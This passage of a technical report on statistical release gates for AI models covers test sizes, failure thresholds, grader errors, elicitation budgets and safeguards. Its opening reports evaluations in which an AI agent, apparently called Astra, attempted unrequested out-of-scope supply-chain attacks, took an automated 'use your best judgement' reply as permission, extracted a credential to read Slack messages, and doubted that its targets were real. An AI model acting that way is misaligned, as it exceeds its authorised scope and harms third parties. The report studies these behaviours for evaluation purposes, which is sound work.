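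The result therefore shows that Astra can plan and attempt such an attack without being asked, and that it did so more often than Sol in these simulations. It is much weaker evidence about the product that customers use. AISI had turned off the cyber filters, which would probably have blocked much of the behaviour. OpenAI also monitors all of the released model's tool use for signs of misalignment. The study did not test the model with these protections in place, so the chance that an attack would get past them is unknown.

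The wording of the task also made a large difference. The original instructions listed the networks in scope, and the internet was not among them. On the ten scenarios that had most often provoked this behaviour in Astra during early testing, it reached the final stage in 26 of 50 runs (52%). When the researchers added the sentence "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope", it did so in 4 of 49 (8%), though with so few runs the true rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 20%.

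Human supervision might also have helped. In those ten scenarios, Astra asked for permission to take a specific action in 82% of runs, and a person could have refused. Instead, the only reply it got was an automated message telling it to proceed using its best judgement, which it treated as permission in 44% of runs. Customers who leave agents to work alone with similar automatic replies would also have no one to refuse such requests.

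Astra may also have attacked more readily because it didn't believe the targets were real. When AISI repeated the evaluation on eight models, Järviniemi and colleagues found that Astra described its tool results as fabricated in its reasoning in 89% of runs, compared with 24% for Sol. This could account for part of the difference between them. Souly and colleagues reply that Astra sometimes attacked targets it had earlier called real. It also claimed to find faults in the simulation that didn't exist, such as a missing character in a complete file fingerprint. Most convincingly, they argue that attacking an out-of-scope target breaks the instructions whether or not the target exists.

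Some features of the test pushed the rate down. Many runs ended with Astra stuck at a simulated CAPTCHA or unable to get a disposable email address, and with more time it might have gone further. The rate outside the simulation could therefore be higher or lower than 29.2%.

Astra did better than Sol in OpenAI's simulation of ordinary coding work, described in section 4, where it took about half as many severe actions. The two results are compatible. If we count a severe action and a supply-chain attack as equally bad, Astra would be worse overall only if situations like AISI's made up more than about one task in 320. If an attack is 100 times as bad, the threshold falls to about one in 32,000. Neither study measured how common such situations are, so the choice between the models depends on how a customer uses them. A company has good reason to prefer Astra for routine programming, but not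 for hard hacking exercises that agents do unsupervised with internet access.

*GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, an analysis by the software security company Socket, points out that even in the favourable simulation, the monitor flagged Astra more often than Sol for searching for credentials. In one of the severe cases, Astra extracted a service's credential and used it to read Slack messages.

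### What the models with no attacks show

The repeat evaluation included Mythos 5, which had already attempted this kind of attack on a real person, so Järviniemi and colleagues could see how well their search worked on a model known to have the fault. Mythos 5 reached the final stage in 60% of runs, compared with 32% for Astra, 8% for Claude Opus 4.8, 7% for Sol, 1% for Opus 5 and 0.3% for Mythos 5.1. Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 never reached it.

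At a rate of 60%, the behaviour would be absent from all ten independent runs in only about one test in 10,000. The clean result for Opus 5.5 is therefore strong evidence that it behaves differently from Mythos 5 in these simulations. It is less certain that this difference would hold in real work, because the newer Anthropic models suspected far more often that they were being tested (see section 9).

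GPT-5.5's clean result is less reassuring for another reason, which the two zeros alone don't show. When Opus 5.5 held back, its reasoning mostly cited the limits of the task or the harm an attack would do. GPT-5.5's reasoning mostly cited practical obstacles, as Mythos 5's did in the runs where it stopped short. Järviniemi and colleagues infer that models that cite practical obstacles might attack more often where attacking is easier.

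The search also had high power only because AISI knew what to look for. The institute acknowledges that a full assessment would require spotting failures that no earlier model has shown, and calls this an "urgent and open technical question".

### Estimating a success rate with an expert's help

Researchers have also tried to use selection to estimate how often an agent would complete a long task without help. In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024), Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied tasks that their agents rarely or never completed. The model proposed several actions at each step, and a human expert chose the best. The researchers then discounted the agent's success to account for the expert's help.

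Højmark and colleagues tested this method later that year in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*. Its estimates varied less than those from simply counting successes, but they were too low on every task. The researchers attributed the underestimates to how the method discounted the expert's help.

An invented example shows how a discount can go wrong. Suppose an expert picks one of ten proposed actions at each of three steps, and the tester divides the success rate by ten for each step. This gives an estimate of one success in 1,000 attempts. But if five of the ten proposals at each step would have worked equally well, the agent would succeed without the expert one time in eight. The estimate is 125 times too low, and underestimating a model's capability is dangerous when the estimate is used for a capability gate. The importance-sampling methods in section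 5 avoid this mistake because they compute each weight from the models' actual probabilities instead of the number of options.

### Systems that keep the best of several candidates

In normal operation, some AI systems generate several candidate answers, rank them with a scoring program, and give the user only the highest-scoring one. Testing single outputs from the underlying model does not measure the failure rate of such a system.

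Selection can make the system much safer or much more dangerous. Suppose 1% of candidates are harmful and the system generates eight for each query. If the scorer always ranks harmful candidates last, the user receives one only when all eight are harmful, which happens once in 10^16 queries. If the scorer always ranks them first, the user receives one whenever any of the eight is harmful, so the failure rate is 1 − 0.99^8, or 7.7%. With 100 candidates it would be 63%. When harmful candidates rank first, the system's average failure rate equals the underlying model's worst-of-N failure rate, so a developer doesn't have to choose between the two criteria.

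Fitas (2026), in *The geometry of AI validation*, gives a general formula for the probability that the selected answer is correct. Let u be a candidate's score percentile, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest, and let f(u) be the probability that a candidate at that percentile is correct. With n independent candidates, the selected answer is correct with probability

θₙ = ∫₀¹ n·uⁿ⁻¹·f(u) du

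The factor n·uⁿ⁻¹ is the probability density of the highest of n percentiles. As n grows, the density concentrates near 1, so reliability increasingly depends on the few candidates the scorer scores highest, which a test with small n rarely samples.

Fitas found that wider search raised average accuracy but lowered it on some problems, which the average alone would not show. On 127 school mathematics problems, a model with 8 billion parameters gave the right answer 76.8% of the time with one candidate and 88.2% with 4,096. But accuracy fell by more than one percentage point on 14 of the problems, and by 48 points on the worst. The same model's accuracy on 164 programming tasks rose from 53.6% with one candidate to 71.5% with 100, but fell by 72 points on one task.

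Repeating a small test more often is not enough to determine a model's accuracy with many more candidates. Suppose a tester knows that average accuracy is exactly 50% for every number of candidates from 1 to 10. By Fitas's formula for the remaining uncertainty, the accuracy with 100 candidates could still be anywhere from 13% to 87%. For the programming tasks, Fitas constructed cases that matched the smaller model's measured averages for 1 to 8 candidates but gave accuracies from 18.6% to 99.2% with 100. A tester who had kept only the averages could not rule out these extremes, though they are mathematical possibilities rather than likely outcomes.

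The remedy is to record each candidate's rank and check more of the high-ranking ones for correctness. If the system will use at most N candidates, the number of answers to check grows only with the logarithm of N. The number of candidates to generate and score grows in proportion to N, because a much smaller sample can't reliably include a fault confined to the top 1/N. In a test with 500 checked answers, this approach reduced the 95th percentile of the largest error across all candidate counts up to 100. The figure fell from 14.3 percentage points to 6.0 for the smaller model, and from 7.9 to 4.8 for a model with 70 billion parameters.

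Fitas studied correct and incorrect answers, not harmful ones, and assumed independent candidates, a fixed scorer and reliable checks. A developer could apply the same approach to harm by replacing the correctness check with a harm grader, but would then have to state in the release criterion how many candidates the system generates. If users can choose how much computing power the system uses for each answer, passing a test at the lowest setting doesn't show that the system would pass at the highest.

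## How thresholds and sample sizes decide who passes

For a release gate that counts failures, the developer must choose how many outputs to test and how many of them may fail. Factories that inspect a sample from each batch of goods use the same kind of rule and call it an acceptance plan. Because outputs vary at random, any plan will sometimes pass a bad model and sometimes fail a good one. Before running the test, the developer can calculate how often each error will happen.

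### Passing a bad model and failing a good one

Suppose a developer considers an average failure rate of 0.1% acceptable and a rate of 0.5% unacceptable. The simplest release test allows no failures in n sampled outputs. If outputs are independent, a model with a failure rate of 0.5% passes with probability 0.995^n, which falls to 5% at n = 598. But a model with a failure rate of 0.1% passes the same 598-output test with probability 0.999^598, or about 55%, so the test also stops about 45% of models that the developer considers acceptable at that rate.

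The remedy is to test more outputs and allow a few failures. If a model fails at rate p, the chance that it has at most c failures in n outputs is

Σ (n choose k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(n − k), summed from k = 0 to c

In about 1,550 outputs, an acceptable model fails between one and two times on average and an unacceptable model nearly eight times, so a limit of three failures separates them fairly well. Each plan in the table passes 5% of unacceptable models.

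| Failures allowed | Outputs tested | Acceptable models that pass |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 598 | 55% |
| 1 | about 950 | 76% |
| 2 | about 1,260 | 87% |
| 3 | about 1,550 | 93% |
| 5 | about 2,100 | 98% |

Here, the gate that allows three failures is a better filter than the one that allows none. If half of all candidate models are unacceptable, about one in 12 of those that pass the zero-failure gate is unacceptable, compared with one in 20 for the three-failure gate.

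Neither plan reliably passes or rejects models whose failure rates fall between the two rates. A model that fails 0.25% of the time has a 46% chance of passing the three-failure gate. Narrowing the gap requires a much larger sample, roughly 14,000 outputs to distinguish 0.1% from 0.2% about as reliably. Dividing both rates by ten multiplies the required sample by ten, which makes testing for the rarest harms impractical (section 6).

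### What each error costs

The 5% in these plans is a convention. A developer can instead set the limit with Kaur's rule from section 6. If releasing an unacceptable model is L times as bad as holding back an acceptable one, the developer should release the model only when the odds that it is unacceptable are no higher than 1/L. The rule also determines how many failures to allow in a test of fixed size.

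Each clean output multiplies the odds that the model is unacceptable by 0.995/0.999, or about 0.996. Each failure multiplies them by 5, because an unacceptable model fails five times as often as an acceptable one. The table shows the result after 1,550 outputs, starting from even odds.

| Failures in 1,550 outputs | Odds that the model is unacceptable | Highest L at which to release it |
|---|---|---|
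| 0 | 0.002 | 500 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 100 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 20 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 4 |
| 4 | 1.27 | 0.8 |

When a model is equally likely to be acceptable or unacceptable before testing, the three-failure gate therefore makes sense only if releasing an unacceptable model is less than about four times as bad as delaying an acceptable one. That ratio seems far too low for most serious harms. A developer that puts it at 50 should allow only one failure, and the gate would then pass 0.4% of unacceptable models but only 54% of acceptable ones. If the ratio is 1,000, even 1,550 outputs with no failures aren't enough to justify release, and the developer needs at least 1,722.

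A larger test reduces both the risk of blocking an acceptable model and the risk of passing an unacceptable one. With 4,000 outputs and a ratio of 50, the rule allows seven failures, and the gate passes about 95% of acceptable models and fewer than 0.1% of unacceptable ones. If a strict limit blocks too many acceptable models, the developer can often fix the problem by testing more outputs.

The starting odds matter as much as the losses. If only one candidate in 26 is unacceptable, the odds start at 1 to 25, and three failures are tolerable up to a loss ratio of about 100. But a developer's confidence in its new model is one of the things a gate is supposed to check. The developer also bears most of the losses from a delay, while other people bear much of the harm from a bad release, so its estimate of L is likely to be too low. If the developer published L and the starting odds, outsiders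 could at least challenge those figures.

### Stopping early

A fixed plan runs all 1,550 outputs even if the first ten fail. That hardly matters for chat replies, because the whole test would take less than three million tokens at the roughly 1,800 that Broadwater (2026) used to generate and grade each reply in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*. The same number of simulated network attacks would take 155 billion tokens at the 100 million that AISI allowed for each.

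A sequential test can stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. In the version developed by the statistician Abraham Wald in the 1940s, the tester starts with the number 1 and multiplies it after each output, by about 0.996 if the output is clean and by 5 if it fails. The test ends with a pass if the number falls to 1/20 and with a fail if it rises to 20.

With these rules, a model passes if its first 747 outputs are all clean, and each failure raises the number of outputs required by about 400. A model fails if it has two failures in the first 57 outputs or three in the first 459. The test takes about 1,200 outputs on average for an acceptable model and about 800 for an unacceptable one. It passes roughly 97% of acceptable models and 5% of unacceptable ones, so it is slightly more accurate than the fixed plan and needs fewer outputs on average. Models with failure rates near 0.25% can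 take many more outputs to test, so the tester also needs a maximum sample size and a rule for tests that reach it.

An ordinary confidence bound is invalid if the tester keeps sampling until the result looks good (Section 1). Wald's test avoids this problem because, if the model is acceptable, the number behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game and stays the same on average. A gambler who starts with £1 has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching £20, so the tester can check after every output without raising the chance of a wrong fail above 5%. The same argument, with the bet reversed, limits the chance of a wrong pass.

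Wald's method compares two hypotheses that the tester fixes in advance. Statisticians have since extended the betting argument to e-processes, which remain valid when the tester uses the results so far to decide when to stop and what to test next. *Sequential Anytime Valid Tests for Efficient Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) uses e-processes to decide when a model has produced enough answers to identify its dominant one. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) applies them to audits in which the auditor chooses each test case based on earlier results, and reports firm conclusions from as few as 20 observations in some cases.

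Twenty observations can be enough to reject a model that fails often, but establishing a failure rate below 0.5% by random sampling requires at least 747 with Wald's test. In the auditing paper, a pass certifies the model as robust, but only if the auditor is good enough at finding failures (the condition on search power from section 7).

Some methods that allow early stopping are also very wasteful when failures are rare. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) puts a margin around the observed failure rate that holds at every sample size at once. With natural logarithms and an error probability δ, the margin after n outputs is

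√( ln(2·log₂(2n) / δ) / (2n) )

With δ at 5%, the margin takes about 132,000 outputs to shrink to 0.5%, even if none of them fail. It shrinks this slowly because the formula allows for the largest possible random variation, which occurs at failure rates near 50%, and variation is far smaller when failures are rare. A developer should check how many failure-free outputs a sequential method needs before accepting it for a release gate.

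Broadwater also suggests a more informal approach, in which the tester stops once the estimated failure rate stops changing much. This is useful for budgeting but doesn't control either error. A model that fails once in 1,000 outputs will produce 50 clean outputs in a row 95% of the time, and its estimated failure rate will stay at zero throughout.

### Outputs from the same prompt

All of these calculations assume independent outputs. If a tester takes many outputs from each prompt, a prompt that fails once is more likely than others to fail again. The within-prompt correlation ρ measures this tendency. In the notation of section 1, where μ is the average failure rate and σ² is the variance of the failure probability from one prompt to the next,

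ρ = σ² / (μ − μ²)

The intraclass correlation ρ is 0 for Model A, which fails equally often on every prompt, and 1 for Model B, which always fails on some prompts and never fails on the rest. With k outputs from each prompt, the variance of the estimated failure rate is 1 + (k − 1)ρ times its value if all outputs were independent. Statisticians call this factor the design effect. Dividing the total number of outputs by it gives the effective sample size.

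Suppose a tester takes 100 outputs from each of 1,000 prompts, and ρ is 0.3. The design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.3 = 30.7, so the 100,000 outputs give as much information about the average as about 3,260 independent ones. Ten outputs per prompt would give as much as about 2,700 independent ones, with a tenth as many outputs. Even 1,000 per prompt would be equivalent to only about 3,330, so a tester who wants a better estimate of the average needs more prompts.

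Effective sample size describes variance, and Kaur calls it only a first approximation for interpreting a count of failures. The approximation can be poor when no outputs fail. In that case, treating the 100,000 outputs as independent gives an upper bound of 0.003% on the failure rate, while using an effective sample size of 3,260 gives 0.09%. If the failure probabilities follow a Beta distribution with the same correlation, the bound is about 0.03%. Kaur recommends modelling the correlation directly, as the Beta calculation does.

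Published results often leave out the information a reader would need to make any of these corrections. Kaur's example is Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2. Anthropic sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts and reported that four prompts produced at least one response more harmful than a standard refusal. The 95% interval for the share of prompts with a problem is 0.33% to 3.09%. Readers can't calculate the share of harmful responses, which is what users experience, because the model card doesn't give the number for each prompt. The rate was 0.24% if each of the four prompts had one harmful response, and 1.2% if all five were harmful.

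Separate runs can also influence one another, and a tester cannot count runs that do so as independent trials. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's test agents exchanged messages during their attack on the AI company Hugging Face.

### When the grader is wrong

A grader can miss real failures and can flag harmless outputs. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give the failure rate that a tester should expect to measure:

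measured rate = sensitivity × true rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − true rate)

Sensitivity is the share of real failures that the grader catches. Suppose the true failure rate is 0.01%, the sensitivity is 90% and the grader flags 0.1% of harmless outputs. In a million outputs, the grader catches 90 of the 100 failures and flags about 1,000 harmless outputs. About 92% of its flags are false, and the measured failure rate is about 11 times the true rate.

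With the same grader's false alarms, an acceptable model with a true failure rate of 0.1% would pass the three-failure gate about 66% of the time instead of 93%. A grader that raises no false alarms but misses half of all failures would let 46% of unacceptable models pass instead of 5%.

A worst-of-N criterion is especially vulnerable to false alarms because it selects the output that the grader scores as most harmful. At the rates in the example, a batch of 1,000 outputs has a 63% chance of containing at least one false alarm and only a 9% chance of containing a real failure that the grader catches, so the output scored as worst is usually a false alarm.

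In principle, the tester can estimate the true failure rate by subtracting the false-alarm rate from the measured rate and dividing by the difference between the sensitivity and the false-alarm rate. But if the real false-alarm rate were 0.11% instead of 0.1%, false alarms could account for the entire estimated failure rate. Measuring the false-alarm rate to within about 0.01 percentage points would take around 100,000 harmless outputs with reliable labels. Having people check every flagged output, about 1,090 in a million, takes much less work. This removes most false alarms but does not recover any missed failures. To estimate how many failures are missed, testers can plant known failures among the outputs, though real ones may be harder to spot.

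A grader can also make different errors on different models. Chouldechova and colleagues construct a case in which two models both fail half the time and the grader is right about 80% of each model's outputs. But the measured failure rates are 46% and 60%, because the grader makes more false alarms on the second model and misses fewer of its failures. Overall accuracy therefore isn't enough to show that a comparison is fair.

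*The Instability of Safety* provides some evidence of such differences in practice. Its grader, Claude 3.5 Haiku, often labelled several identical answers to the same prompt. It gave mixed labels to nine of 154 such sets from Qwen 2.5 7B, but to only one of 643 from Llama 3.1 8B. Some of Qwen's apparent instability therefore came from the grader.

Evaluators first have to define what counts as a failure. Broadwater drew 9,000 outputs from each of two small models, Google's Gemma 3N E4B and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B, and applied three definitions to the same outputs.

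| What counts as a failure | Gemma 3N E4B | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 5.4% | 1.3% |
| Harmful answers and other failures to refuse | 19.5% | 1.7% |
| Both of these and gibberish | 19.5% | 7.8% |

With a limit of 5%, GPT-OSS-20B would pass under the first two definitions and fail under the third. Gemma looks 11 times worse than GPT-OSS-20B under the second definition but 2.5 times worse under the third. The third may be sensible for a product that must be reliable, but gibberish is not a safety problem in most uses. A developer shouldn't be able to choose the definition after seeing the table.

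### Many categories and many attempts

Developers usually test many kinds of failure at once. If a good model has a 5% chance of a false alarm in each of 20 independent categories, it has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. If each category uses the three-failure plan, an acceptable model passes all 20 about 23% of the time.

The developer can lower the chance of a false alarm in each category to keep the overall chance reasonable. To pass 93% of acceptable models overall, while still stopping 95% of models that are unacceptable in any given category, each category would need about 2,900 outputs and a limit of eight failures, nearly doubling the size of the test. Dismissing an occasional failed category as bad luck would require no extra outputs, but the developer would then have no way to tell bad luck from a real problem.

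Repeated attempts cause the opposite error, which is passing an unacceptable model. If such a model has a 5% chance of passing each test, it has a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten independent tests. A developer could cause this error without intending to cheat, by making small changes to a failed model that don't affect the fault, retesting after each one, and stopping at the first pass.

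If the model hasn't changed between tests, the developer should combine all the results. If it has changed, the developer can divide the permitted chance of a wrong pass among the attempts. Allowing 0.5% in each of ten attempts keeps the total below 5% and raises the number of outputs that must all pass from 598 to 1,058. Reusing the same prompts would make the tests less independent, so retesting would add less to the chance of a lucky pass, but the developer might then train the model to handle only those prompts.

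Outsiders can't make these corrections unless they know how many tests the developer ran. Kaur recommends that, before deciding on a release, developers register the categories, the failure rates they want to detect, the sampling method and the decision rule. For a release gate, they should also register the number of earlier attempts.

### How many outputs per prompt

Researchers have recommended very different numbers of outputs per prompt, mostly because they were trying to measure different things.

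*The Instability of Safety*, first published in December 2025, advised taking at least three outputs (section 1) to find a model's usual response to a prompt. It classed each response from Llama 3.1 8B as a refusal, partial help or full compliance, and treated the most common of 20 labels as correct. Three outputs matched that label 95.1% of the time, and ten matched it 97.8%. The October 2026 revision no longer recommends three outputs for every temperature. Matching the majority label more than 97% of the time took one output at temperature 0, three at 0.3, and more than three at 0.7 and 1.

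A majority label is the wrong target for most release gates. If a model complies with a dangerous request 30% of the time, its majority label is still a refusal, and a larger sample only makes that label more certain. In the study's data, among prompt-model pairs with at least one full compliance in 20 outputs, the typical expected number of attempts before the first compliance was only two.

In February 2026, Broadwater set out to estimate the failure rate rather than the typical response, and found that estimates changed little after 20 to 50 outputs per prompt. The models failed on several per cent of outputs, often enough for samples of that size to detect. The estimate for any single prompt is still rough. If the true rate is 5%, 50 outputs give a standard error of about three percentage points. Even 50 outputs with no failures are compatible with a true rate of nearly 6%.

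Testing for rare failures takes far more samples. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that one prompt's failure probability is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 outputs from that prompt without a failure.

| What the tester wants to know about a prompt | Outputs needed |
|---|---|
| The model's usual response | 1 to 3 at low temperature, more at high temperature |
| A rough failure rate, if it is several per cent | 20 to 50 |
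| Whether the failure probability is below 0.1% | about 3,000 |

A developer measuring only the average failure rate in ordinary use may need just one output per prompt, if it has enough prompts. Sampling more outputs per prompt makes sense when suitable prompts are scarce, or when the developer is worried about users repeating a request.

### Absolute and relative limits

The plans so far use absolute limits, such as 0.1%. A gate can also require that a new model fail no more often than another model. AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, uses both kinds of limit. It grades chat systems by the share of their responses that violate its rules, on 12,000 unpublished prompts covering 12 kinds of hazard.

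| Grade | Violating responses |
|---|---|
| Excellent | under 0.1% |
| Very Good | less than 0.5 times the reference system's |
| Good | 0.5 to 1.5 times the reference system's |
| Fair | more than 1.5 times the reference system's |
| Poor | more than 3 times the reference system's |

The reference combines the results of the two best-performing open-weight models with fewer than 15 billion parameters, according to MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*. "Good" therefore means about as safe as the best small open models. That may not be safe enough for a particular use, and MLCommons warns that a good result doesn't show that a model is safe.

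A relative limit is practical because nobody has to decide what failure rate society should accept, and unusually hard prompts are hard for the reference as well. But the limit moves with the reference. A model that violates the rules in 1.2% of responses is rated Good if the reference does so in 2%. If better open models bring the reference down to 0.5%, the same model is rated Fair, although its behaviour hasn't changed. That is reasonable in a guide for buyers, who can switch to a safer product, but it is a poor way to define tolerable harm.

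A relative limit can also loosen over time if the developer compares each model with its predecessor. If each model may fail up to 1.5 times as often as the last, the failure rate could rise more than sevenfold over five releases. Wallace and colleagues raised a similar concern about open models that each add a little risk (section 3).

The absolute limit for Excellent doesn't have this problem, but the test can barely measure a rate that low. In 12,000 responses, a rate below 0.1% means at most 11 violations. A model whose true rate is exactly 0.1% would have about a 46% chance of meeting that limit. MLCommons also grades each hazard separately, with an average of 1,000 prompts per hazard, so a model would typically need to have no violations on a hazard to be graded Excellent on it. A model with a true rate of 0.3% has about a 5% chance of doing so. If 0.1% of safe responses were wrongly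 flagged, even a perfect model would average 12 apparent violations, one more than the top overall grade allows.

Any relative limit requires a fair comparison. Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for comparing attack success rates, the share of harmful goals on which an attack succeeds. The rates must estimate quantities that are meaningful to compare, and each rate must validly measure its quantity.

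Their example of the first condition is a comparison of two attacks on the model Llama 2 13B. An earlier study reported success rates of 89% for its own method, which varies the sampling settings, and 31% for a rival that adds optimised text to the request. The first figure came from choosing the best of 392 outputs per request, and the second from a single output. A request that succeeds 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts, so the figures don't show which method is better.

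Chouldechova and colleagues then simply repeated harmful requests to the smaller Llama 2 7B. With 50 outputs per request at a very high temperature, they obtained at least one harmful answer to 83% of the requests. In another study, the best of 17 specialised attacks achieved 88% with a similar number of attempts. The two studies used different graders, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but much of that attack's apparent effectiveness may have come from repetition.

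The second condition can fail because of the grader or because of the prompts. In one published set of supposedly harmful requests, Chouldechova and colleagues found a question asking for tips on using adult dating apps. They judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy for only one of the set's ten prompts about political activity. A model that answers such questions gets a high failure rate even though it may be perfectly safe. A gate that used this set would partly measure how often the model refuses harmless requests, so a developer could pass by making the model less useful.

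## How elicitation effort and test recognition change the result

A measured success or failure rate describes a model together with its set-up, which includes the prompt, the tools, the number of attempts, the computing budget and any safeguards. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic AI evaluations, a claim about a model's capabilities that leaves out the set-up is "really just a claim about a testing configuration". The audit cites 2024 work by METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models. METR found that better elicitation made much more difference on some agent tasks than a newer version of the model. A developer can therefore move a model's result across a threshold by changing only the set-up.

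### Errors that a larger sample cannot fix

Testers who give a model too few tokens or poor tools will underestimate what it can do. Taking more samples under the same conditions reduces sampling error, the chance variation behind the calculations in section 8, but it doesn't reduce this bias.

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* gives the example of a model that succeeds in 5% of attempts with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. Suppose a capability gate stops any model that succeeds more than 20% of the time. At the smaller budget, the standard error would be about two percentage points after 100 attempts and 0.2 after 10,000. With 10,000 attempts, the tester could report a 95% confidence interval of 4.6% to 5.4%, and the model would pass. But that estimate would be 25 points too low for an attacker using the larger budget.

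The same thing can happen when a test finds no successes. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model it tested could complete The Last Ones, the simulated corporate network from section 3, with a budget below 30 million tokens. A thousand runs capped at 20 million tokens would presumably all have failed, and the rule of three would have put the success rate below 0.3%. Yet Mythos Preview sometimes completed the network with 100 million tokens (section 3).

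A worst-of-N gate therefore has to fix the token budget for each attempt as well as N. Five runs of 20 million tokens use as many tokens in total as one run of 100 million, but they can't replace it if every run stops too early. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) found in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* that splitting a fixed budget between separate attempts helped most on question-answering tests and least on tasks where the model changes files or programs as it works.

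### What larger budgets reveal

McFadyen and colleagues, most of them at AISI, tested six models released between May 2025 and March 2026 on five difficult benchmarks. They allowed 5 to 30 million tokens per run, and their software summarised earlier work whenever a model's working memory filled up. A model could submit up to 999 answers per run. In half of the runs it received feedback on whether each answer was right, and in the other half it received only confirmation that the answer had been saved.

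| Benchmark | Increase in token budget | Gain from the larger budget | Gain from resubmitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million to 10 million | 11.7 points | 6.4 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 to 5 million | 11.9 points | 17.3 points |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million to 10 million | 1.3 points | 10.4 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million to 30 million | 0.3 points | 14.4 points |
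| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 to 10 million | 0.3 points | 14.2 points |

The budgets on the left of each range are typical of published tests. The two gains overlap, so they can't be added. The FrontierMath figure is uncertain because it comes from only 12 problems and varied widely between models.

Feedback made the largest difference on Humanity's Last Exam, where resubmitting answers added 25.2 points when models were told whether they were right and 9.3 points when they weren't. Which figure is relevant depends on the threat, because someone attacking a computer can see whether the attack worked, but someone following instructions for a toxin may not be able to. McFadyen and colleagues counted a run as solved if any of its answers was correct. When they scored only the first or last answer, results fell on most benchmarks, especially HealthBench, where models often replaced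 a good answer with a worse one.

AISI has also found large effects on hacking tasks, which, unlike these five benchmarks, measure a dangerous capability. In its work with the security company Irregular, success rates rose by roughly the same amount each time the token budget doubled, and models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. AISI warns that it had too few runs to estimate the true success rates precisely. In the later study by McFadyen and colleagues, all ten models examined on AISI's hacking challenges were still improving at 50 million tokens.

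AISI also measures an 80% time horizon, the length of task (in skilled human working time) that a model completes 80% of the time. For the best current models, raising the token budget from 2.5 million to 50 million increased the estimated horizon on hacking tasks from about two hours to about 14 hours. If the release threshold were eight hours, these models would pass at the smaller budget and fail at the larger one.

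The 14-hour estimate is probably rough. In May 2026, AISI wrote that without the 2.5 million cap, success rates were so high that it could not calculate a time horizon. It keeps the cap and uses deliberately simple agent software so that it can compare models on the same scale. A small budget is reasonable for tracking progress, but a developer can't rule out a dangerous capability with a test that AISI says understates what models can do.

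### How much elicitation is enough

If testers may use any prompt, tool or amount of further training, they might be able to make almost any model fail, so a gate that allowed unlimited elicitation might block almost every model. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, states that there will always be some way to improve a model's performance, so elicitation has no natural stopping point. It proposes measuring what a model could do with about as much effort as a motivated bad actor would make. Exceeding that effort would be more cautious, but the paper describes this as probably too conservative and leaves open how much effort is appropriate.

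The evidence doesn't support the strongest version of the objection. All six models stopped improving on HealthBench within 16,000 tokens. On The Last Ones, the oldest model tested, Claude Sonnet 4.5, levelled off after little progress. OpenAI's gpt-oss stayed below the company's High level even after researchers trained it to be as dangerous as they could (section 3). But hacking scores may keep rising as long as testers keep increasing the budget, so a release criterion for hacking needs to state the budget used.

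Current guidance mostly bases that budget on the threat. The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), the general-purpose AI code described in section 2, defines elicitation as work to measure the full range of capabilities and behaviour "that can likely be attained". One of its appendices, summarised in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), requires elicitation that matches both the capabilities of potential misusers and the model's expected use. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for developers, is stricter. To rule out a task, testers must show that the model can't do it even with the kind of effort a malicious actor who had its weights and code might make, including further training and the best available tools.

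Developers don't always show that their tests meet such a standard. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company's framework 50% on this criterion. The company acknowledged in the framework that other actors might put much more effort into elicitation than it did, but didn't explain why its own effort was enough.

Irregular measures cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. At AISI's limit of 50 million tokens, a run cost about $10 on average and always less than $60, so an ordinary criminal could easily afford these budgets. If 5% of $10 runs succeed, each success costs $200. Cost per success should be high when runs stop too early, fall as the budget grows, and rise again once the extra tokens mostly prolong runs that would fail anyway. The lowest cost per success is what an efficient attacker would pay.

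A gate could require that a dangerous success cost at least a stated sum. By the rule of three, 300 failed runs at $10 each put the success rate below 1% and the average cost of a success above $1,000. The tester has spent $3,000, three times that bound. The ratio is the same at any scale, so showing that a success costs at least $1 million on average takes about $3 million of failed runs. A lucky attacker could still pay far less than the average, which is why the stricter standard in section 3 required 58 times the attacker's budget.

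Money is an incomplete measure of the threat, because token prices tend to fall and a state may not care about the cost. McFadyen and colleagues suggest looking at both ends of the curve. High-budget results show what well-resourced attackers could do, and low-budget results show what is available to everyone else. A developer could then set a different limit for each group.

### Testing with and without safeguards

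Like a small budget, safeguards can hide a capability, as they did when the released gpt-oss refused to answer the biology questions in section 3. In *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, a position paper from the research organisation FAR.AI, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) argue that developers should test models with and without safeguards and report both sets of results. Tests without safeguards estimate the harm possible if someone bypasses the protections or steals the model, while tests with them estimate what users can get from the released product.

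| Dangerous capability without safeguards | Refusal with safeguards | What Bowen and colleagues conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Not found | Consistent | Probably safe to run as a service or publish as weights |
| Not found | Weak | May be safe to deploy, but the safeguards need work before a more capable model arrives |
| Found | Consistent | May be safe as a restricted service, but not with published weights |
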